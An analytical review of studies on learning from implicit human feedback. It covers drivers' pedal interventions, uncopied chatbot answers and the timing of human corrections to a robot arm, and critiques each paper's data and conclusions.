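A person who watches without pressing anything may still react visibly. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi pick up passengers and crash into obstacles. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, but nobody asked them to teach it or to react. Six of the researchers then watched the faces alongside a disguised version of the game and tried to rank three kinds of object by value. They averaged 0.21 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is the average for random guessing. Only one of them, who scored 0.57, did clearly better than chance.

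Cui and colleagues also trained a neural network to estimate rewards from such reactions. A frown at step four could help distinguish a supervisor who approves of the crossing from one who dislikes it but won't get up to press the button. Still, five of the six researchers couldn't reliably read the viewers' faces, even though the viewers had money at stake. Someone who has watched the same arm deliver coffee for a month will probably react less than those viewers did.

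### Drivers who leave the pedals alone

Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tested an interpretation of non-intervention and separately asked people whether they were satisfied. In a driving simulator, they used a system that controls a car's speed but not its steering. Drivers can override it with the pedals or change its set speed. The standard version doesn't retain these changes, while the adaptive version uses them to adjust its speed at the same places on the next drive. Where the driver doesn't intervene, the adaptive version leaves the speed unchanged.

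When a driver uses a pedal, the adaptive version first extends her intervention backwards along the road by up to three seconds of driving, because people react late. It then averages her speed with the system's, because people also tend to overcorrect, and smooths the result.

Suppose the system drives a stretch at 70 km/h and the driver would like 80, but she doesn't intervene over differences of less than 3 km/h. On the first drive she accelerates to 80, and the system settles on the average, 75. On the second she does the same, and it settles on 77.5. On the third she does nothing, so the speed stays at 77.5. Her inaction means that the speed is within 3 km/h of the one she wants, and the system never reaches 80.

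The study had 43 participants, all regular users of driver assistance. They drove the same 4.5 km rural route three times with each version, and were free to intervene on the first two drives but told not to on the last. Then they filled in questionnaires. Because they had been told not to intervene on the last drive, their not doing so was no evidence of their preferences, but the drive let them experience each version's final speed profile.

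| Measure | Standard version | Adaptive version |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speed profile (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Share of driving time with any intervention | 54.7% | 23.0% |
| Share of driving time with a pedal intervention | 22.3% | 12.0% |
| Share of driving time with a changed set speed | 39.8% | 12.4% |

All of these differences were statistically significant, and 40 of the 43 drivers preferred the adaptive version's speed profile. The fall in set-speed changes needs careful interpretation, because the adaptive version carried over a driver's earlier changes and the researchers counted only new ones. For the standard version, they counted all the time during which a changed speed was active. The lower figure does show that drivers had less to do, but a driver who wanted the same set speed on every drive would appear to intervene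 less with the adaptive version even though her preference was the same.

Fewer interventions and higher satisfaction are what we would expect if silence means satisfaction. But the study doesn't report whether the drivers who stopped intervening were the ones who became more satisfied, so it is weaker evidence about individual drivers. Everyone also drove the standard version first, because the adaptive version needed their earlier interventions to learn from. By the later drives they knew the route and may have grown tired of correcting the car. A control group that drove the standard version throughout would have helped separate these effects from those of the car's learning.

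The drivers' comments show more directly how doing nothing can be misread. Six people gave the adaptive version a lower score for general satisfaction than the standard one, though only three preferred the standard speed profile. Several drivers said they liked the adaptive version's speeds better but rated it lower overall because it didn't explain what it was doing. They couldn't express that complaint by pressing a pedal. A driver who leaves the pedals alone may therefore accept the speed but be unhappy with the system, and a learner that only adjusts speed won't detect that unhappiness.

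A driver's silence in one place may also be weak evidence of what they want in another. Schwager and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that drivers intervened consistently in particular curves but not in similar ones. This is why the adaptive version changes the car's driving only where someone intervened, instead of trying to learn a general driving style. It also learned from accidental interventions, and some drivers found the results irritating to undo. The researchers suggest acting only on interventions that a driver repeats over several drives. That would filter out accidental ones, but the driver would have to correct the car more often before it changed.

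### Missing feedback in everyday software

Records of people using software contain far more silence than any laboratory study. When someone copies a chatbot's answer, she probably found it useful, but most answers receive no such response. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, explain why a learner shouldn't treat the rest as failures. In their model, a copy happens only if the user likes the answer and is also inclined to copy an answer of that kind. An answer without a copy can therefore belong to any of three groups:

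- She disliked it, but would have copied it if she had liked it.
- She liked it, but had no reason to copy it.
- She disliked it and wouldn't have copied it anyway.

The missing copy reflects her opinion only in the first group. How often that happens depends on the type of conversation. Suppose users like 60% of answers and copy only answers they like. If they copy half of the factual answers they like, an uncopied factual answer still has a 43% chance of being one they liked. If they copy only 5% of the casual replies they like, an uncopied casual reply has a 59% chance, almost the same as the original 60%. A learner that labels every uncopied answer as disliked will be wrong about many of the uncopied factual answers and most of the uncopied casual replies.

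Wang and colleagues train two estimates together, one of whether the user likes an answer and one of whether she would act on it. For each uncopied answer, the learner uses its current estimates to calculate the probability that the answer belongs to each of the three groups, then updates both estimates and repeats. Wang and colleagues prove that this gives the right training objective on average if the group probabilities are correct.

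Those probabilities are hard to estimate because copying reveals only their product. If users copy 30% of a certain kind of answer, they may like all of those answers and copy 30% of them, or like only 30% and copy every one they like. The learner needs some further assumption or information to separate how often users like an answer from how often they copy the answers they like. For a similar reason, it is hard to tell whether a supervisor who doesn't press stop is inattentive or has a high threshold for pressing it.

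The experiments didn't use real copying. Wang and colleagues took three datasets in which each answer already had an explicit rating, and simulated which of the liked answers a user would act on. This let them check the learner against the original ratings. The table gives the share of the variation in those ratings that each version explained:

| Version | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
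|---|---|---|---|
| Every missing response counts as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Assumes no liked answers among the missing responses | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Doesn't learn how the inclination to respond varies | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Full method | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Mistaking silence for dislike did the most harm when users rarely responded. On UltraFeedback, the full method led by about 0.65 when users acted on 10% of the answers they liked, but by only about 0.10 when they acted on 90%. The simulation also assumed that copying an answer always means approval. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real users misclick, and someone might also copy a terrible answer to show a colleague.

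With software agents, silence can also result from a setting. The experienced Claude Code users mentioned earlier rely more on automatic approval than newcomers do. An automatically approved step runs without anyone deciding to allow it, so it is much weaker evidence than a step that a user read and approved. These users' readiness to interrupt doesn't show that they looked at any particular step they let pass. Records used for learning would need to include, for each step, whether the agent had asked for permission and whether the user had the session open.

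## Studies of when people stop or correct a robot

It is usually hard to tell afterwards whether an intervention was needless. A group at Yale University avoided this problem by deciding in advance how every run of a robot arm would end, so they could compare what the arm had been about to do with whether people corrected it.

Three papers draw on these experiments, so agreement between them counts for less than agreement between separate studies. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 60 participants, who made about 1,950 corrections in 3,840 runs. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used a larger set of 3,585 corrections, made by 120 participants in 7,435 runs. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used 876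 of those corrections. Both 2026 papers cite the 2025 study as the source of all 120 participants, but neither explains why it analysed 60.

Each of the 60 participants supervised a robot arm as it tried 64 times to put a block into the hole of the same colour, and could take hold of the arm at any time to guide it. The researchers programmed the arm to succeed on 75% of attempts for half the participants and 25% for the other half. When it failed, it headed for either a hole of the wrong colour or a spot near the right hole.

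They also varied how easy the motion was to read. Legible motion exaggerates the arm's direction so that an observer can tell early where it is going. Predictable motion takes a short, efficient path, and illegible motion first heads towards holes the arm won't use. The arm followed fixed plans and everyone received the full bonus, but participants believed that the arm was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded.

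### Earlier corrections for a better robot

People corrected the competent arm earlier than the incompetent one. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought people would trust the competent arm. With legible motion, an average of 16.1% of the path remained when people corrected the competent arm, and 4.4% when they corrected the incompetent one. With predictable motion, the figures were 14.2% and 4.6%. The researchers found no such difference with illegible motion.

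Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect a lot from a competent robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, while they give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. If so, the threshold for intervening depends on the robot's record. Someone used to good performance could correct a slightly crooked path that someone used to bad performance would leave uncorrected, even if both want the same thing.

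Another possible explanation is that their averages include corrections of runs that would have succeeded. The error rates they report imply that these needless corrections made up about a quarter of all corrections of the competent arm. People can wait until the last moment to correct a failing run, but a needless correction has to come before the arm succeeds. If people corrected failing runs equally late with both arms, the needless corrections could produce the whole difference for legible motion if they came, on average, with about half the path left. Separate timings for failing and succeeding runs would show which explanation is right.

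Legible motion didn't measurably improve people's predictions of success or failure, and the study found no evidence that it led to earlier corrections. With only ten people in each combination of conditions, the study could easily have missed such effects. The timing analysis also treated every correction as independent, although each person made many, so the timing differences it found are less certain than they appear.

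### Silence on runs that failed

The 2025 paper reports how often people left failing runs alone and how often they corrected runs that would have succeeded. The numbers of runs in this table follow from the design, and the correction counts come from the paper's appendix:

| | Incompetent arm | Competent arm |
|---|---|---|
| Runs due to fail | 1,440 | 480 |
| Runs due to succeed | 480 | 1,440 |
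| Runs people corrected | 1,411 | 539 |
| Reported share of failing runs left alone | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Reported share of succeeding runs corrected | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Reported share of uncorrected runs that were due to fail | 4.1% | 7.1% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that people miss more failures by an incompetent robot and make more needless corrections to a competent one. The first conclusion doesn't fit their counts. If people had left alone 11.3% of the incompetent arm's failures, they would have made about 1,287 corrections instead of 1,411, and failures would have made up about 26% of the uncorrected runs instead of 4.1%.

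The numbers fit much better if the two arms' rates were accidentally swapped in both the fourth row and the last row. If people left 2.8% of its failures alone, the incompetent arm would have received about 1,409 corrections, almost exactly the recorded number. The competent arm would have received about 568, still somewhat more than the 539 recorded. So people probably missed more of the competent robot's failures, as the researchers had predicted.

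The finding about needless corrections seems more reliable. People corrected the competent arm 539 times when it was due to fail only 480 times, so at least 59 of those corrections were needless. But the paper also reports that the share of corrections that were needless did not differ significantly between the arms, which is hard to reconcile with its table. The table's rates imply a share of about 25% for the competent arm and less than 1% for the incompetent one, and resolving the discrepancy would require the raw data.

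The correct labels matter to a learner because they change the strength of silence as evidence. These ratios show how strongly each response favours one outcome of the run over the other:

| Response and what it favours | Incompetent arm | Competent arm |
|---|---|---|
| Correction favours "due to fail", rates as printed | 44 to 1 | 9.9 to 1 |
| Correction favours "due to fail", missed rates exchanged | 48 to 1 | 9.0 to 1 |
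| Silence favours "due to succeed", rates as printed | 8.7 to 1 | 32 to 1 |
| Silence favours "due to succeed", missed rates exchanged | 35 to 1 | 8.0 to 1 |

Swapping the rates hardly affects corrections but reverses the ranking for silence. Either way, silence was quite strong evidence in this study, where people stood beside the arm with nothing else to do. They also missed significantly fewer failures in the second half of the session than in the first. These ratios concern whether the arm would fail at a task that everyone understood, so they wouldn't carry over directly to a learner inferring what someone wants.

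### Effort and precision

Models of physical corrections commonly assume that people trade precision against effort. The 2025 paper tested this by correlating how close each correction brought the block to the right position with how much force the person applied over time. It reports a weak positive correlation in every condition and presents this as support for the assumption.

The support comes from only two of the six conditions. With the incompetent arm, the correlation was 0.18 for predictable motion and 0.17 for illegible motion. In the other four conditions it was between 0.01 and 0.07, too low to distinguish from zero with the number of corrections available. The paper also reports a significantly weaker correlation when the incompetent arm moved legibly than when it moved predictably (p = 0.0075). But that was one of 11 comparisons, and the difference isn't significant after the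 researchers' chosen correction for multiple tests. A learner therefore has little reason to assume that someone who pushed harder was also more precise.

### Predicting when someone will step in

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald trained a neural network to predict whether and when a person would correct the arm. At each moment, the network received seven measures of the arm's motion so far, including its distance from the correct hole, how directly it was heading there, and how steadily it moved. Two of the measures compared the arm's motion with a smooth path to the correct hole, which stood in for how a person might expect the arm to continue.

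For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on a single measure, path efficiency, to represent the usual Boltzmann account of corrections. The network with seven measures was better at identifying corrected moments, especially when the data included late corrections. It was also better at predicting how many runs people would correct. Leaving out any single measure made only a modest difference. Leaving out distance from the hole improved the predictions in several tests, perhaps because people watch how the arm moves more than how far it has left to go.

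The researchers conclude that people's decisions depend on the path's history as well as its current state. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of history, because the network that received only efficiency also saw the whole path up to the present moment. The comparison does show that several aspects of motion predict corrections better than efficiency alone. To test the effect of history, the researchers would have needed a network that received all seven measures for only the present moment.

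### What the timing adds about the goal

The timing of a correction can help a robot work out where a person wants it to put a block. If the arm is moving straight towards a red hole, someone who wants the block there has little reason to interrupt. An interruption therefore makes the red hole less likely to be the goal, even before the person has moved the arm.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald combine this evidence with the position where the person grabs the arm and the direction of the first push. For each possible goal *g*, the learner calculates

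probability of *g* ∝ P(timing given *g*)^0.8 × P(grab and first push given *g*)^0.2

The exponents set how much each kind of evidence counts. Suppose the timing favours blue over green by 2 to 1 and the first push favours it by 1.5 to 1. Multiplying the ratios directly would give 3 to 1, while the weighted formula gives about 1.9 to 1. The researchers chose the exponents that gave the lowest error in a trial with corrections from the first 80% of the path.

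For corrections in the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the path, the combination identified the goal better than either kind of evidence alone. With the latest corrections included, the combination did worse than the grab and first push alone. In those late corrections, people often grabbed the arm close to the correct hole, so their hand position already indicated the goal.

The researchers then replaced the grab and first push with the position where the person let go. Timing no longer improved the estimate at any stage, because people usually released the arm very close to the goal. The weights may also have contributed, since the researchers kept the ones they had chosen for the start of a correction. If the release position favours one hole by 1,000 to 1, an exponent of 0.2 cuts that to about 4 to 1. A fairer test would measure whether timing improves the estimate when the release position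 has its full weight.

Timing should therefore matter most when a person gives little other information, as with a stop button. But participants in these experiments had no stop button, and an experimenter behind a curtain had the only emergency stop.

### Preferences from before and after a correction

Wang and Fitzgerald turn each correction into pairs of better and worse behaviour. Suppose the mug's supervisor takes over after step four and guides the arm around the laptop. Their method can build pairs from the part after the takeover in two ways:

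- **Whole paths:** her detour is better on average than the rest of the straight path.
- **Point by point:** the method divides both paths into 30 matching points, and each point on her detour is better than its counterpart on the straight path.

It can also build pairs from the part before the takeover:

- **Steadily falling value:** step one is better than step two, step two is better than step three, and so on until she takes over.
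- **Peak and drop:** the steps get better up to some point, perhaps step two, and then get worse until she takes over.

The steadily falling version slightly penalizes the arm's initial movement even when its direction was sensible. The peak-and-drop version avoids this, but the peak is not observed, so the method starts with an estimate of where it was, fits the values, revises the estimate and repeats.

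A neural network then learns a value function, which scores how good a state is for a possible goal. The network assigns a preference the probability Φ((value of the preferred state − value of the other state) / 0.1), where Φ is again the cumulative normal curve. It trains on runs with known goals and learns values that make the preferences fit the true goal better than they fit other positions.

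The researchers tested the value functions by using them to infer the goal and predict how soon a correction would come. They scored the goal inference by measuring the mismatch between the learner's probabilities and a target centred on the correct hole. A perfect match scores 0, and treating every position on the board as equally likely would score about 2.8.

| Preferences used | Mismatch in inferring the goal | Average error in forecasting the correction |
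|---|---|---|
| Whole paths | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
| Point by point | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Steadily falling value | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Peak and drop | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

The point-by-point preferences were best for inferring the goal, and steadily falling value was best for forecasting. A learner that kept a separate value function for each did well at both tasks, but it did not significantly outperform the better of its two parts on either one.

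Unsurprisingly, corrected paths reveal the goal when people let go of the arm beside it. The low mismatch for steadily falling value is harder to explain, because that learner uses only the arm's motion before anyone touched it. Part of the reason may be that the same holes appeared in the training and test runs. Testing the learner with holes in new positions would show whether it had learned something more general.

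Wang and Fitzgerald shuffled the values before each forecast to check whether their order mattered. Errors rose significantly for every learner except the point-by-point one. This shows that order carries information, but not that people judge the whole history, because shuffling also hides which value is the most recent. A test that gave less weight to older values provides better evidence. With strong discounting, the error for steadily falling value was 1.49 seconds, compared with 1.18 without discounting. Information from earlier in the run therefore improved the forecast, though it may only have indicated how long the run had lasted.

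They also compared their learners with an adaptation of MILE, Korkmaz and Bıyık's method for predicting takeovers. The combined learner did significantly better than the adaptation at both tasks. When the test runs came only from people whose corrections weren't used in training, the adaptation became significantly worse at inferring goals, while the combined learner didn't get significantly worse at either task. But the adaptation learns values instead of a policy for the robot and estimates the expected behaviour from sampled next states, so the comparison doesn't show how well the original MILE would have done.

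### Falling value and "good enough"

Expert Intervention Learning treats most of the steps before a takeover as good enough. In the steadily falling version, each of those steps is worse than the one before. Both can be true if people tolerate declining performance until it crosses a threshold. Suppose the supervisor values four successive states at 8, 7, 6 and 4, and takes over when the value drops below 5. The value falls at every step, but the first three states are still good enough.

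The success of steadily falling value doesn't establish that people's opinions actually fell this way. Wang and Fitzgerald built the fall into the training data, and the network found values to match. People may also use a different threshold, based on whether the robot is making progress. The next table compares someone who acts when the value is below 5 with someone who acts when it is no higher than it was two states earlier:

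| Values of four successive states | Threshold on the value itself | Threshold on progress |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 7, 6, 4 (getting worse) | acts at the fourth | acts at the third |
| 7, 7, 7, 7 (stuck) | stays silent | acts at the third |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 (recovering) | acts at the first | stays silent |

When a person's threshold for intervening is on progress, they may stay silent while the robot's behaviour is bad but improving, so their silence doesn't mean the behaviour was good enough. A learner that labels all four recovering states as acceptable would then be wrong about the first three.

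A study from outside Yale suggests that people do respond to progress. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising simulated robot arms on three tasks, and estimated the value of each state with a separately trained policy. Compared with the best available action, the robot's current action was nearly as good when people intervened as when they didn't. People tended to intervene when the value had stalled or fallen over the preceding steps. This counts against models in which people react to a single bad action, such as the simulated supervisor that Luo and colleagues used to test RLIF.

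Teegavarapu and colleagues then built a simulated supervisor that intervenes with one probability when recent progress falls below a threshold and another when it doesn't. It ranked six learning methods in the same order as trials with real people did, while two other simulated supervisors did not. The researchers had used human data to tune the threshold and the length of the period that counted as recent. They also measured progress by their policy's estimate of success, not by asking people how they thought the robot was doing.

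The threshold also differs between people. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, 27 people supervised a simulated robot exploring tunnels and could intervene once in each of four scenarios. Novices intervened significantly earlier than people with more experience. In one scenario, the robot explored more ground when left alone than after people intervened.

People's confidence ratings may not help a learner decide whose interventions to trust. Novices were about as confident as the most experienced group (7.0 versus 6.8 out of 10), but the robot didn't cover significantly more ground after novices intervened than it did by itself. The most experienced group had only five people, and only 19 of the 27 participants gave usable confidence ratings.

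### The runs people left alone

The 876 corrections behind the preference pairs are an unusual sample because they all came in the first 90% of the arm's path, while about three-quarters of the corrections in the full data set came in the last 10%. Participants had little reason to step in early, since they could still guide the block into the right hole at the last moment. Someone watching a mug approach her laptop would need to step in sooner.

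Wang and Fitzgerald also left out every run that nobody corrected. Their forecasts estimate how soon a correction will come, given that one is coming and that the learner knows the correct hole. The forecasts can't show whether value also falls in runs that people leave uncorrected. If it falls just as often in those runs, a decline is little help in predicting whether someone will step in. The full data set contains about 3,850 uncorrected runs, so the researchers could check this without recruiting anyone.

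Other questions need new experiments. Everyone in the Yale data was told to match colours, so researchers can't use it to test how well timing reveals a preference they don't already know. Testing on unseen participants is useful, but they came from the same university community and supervised the same arm doing the same task. To study stops in particular, researchers could give some participants only a stop button and let others guide the arm, then show both groups the same planned runs. They could also give participants other work to do, to measure how many missed failures came from looking away.
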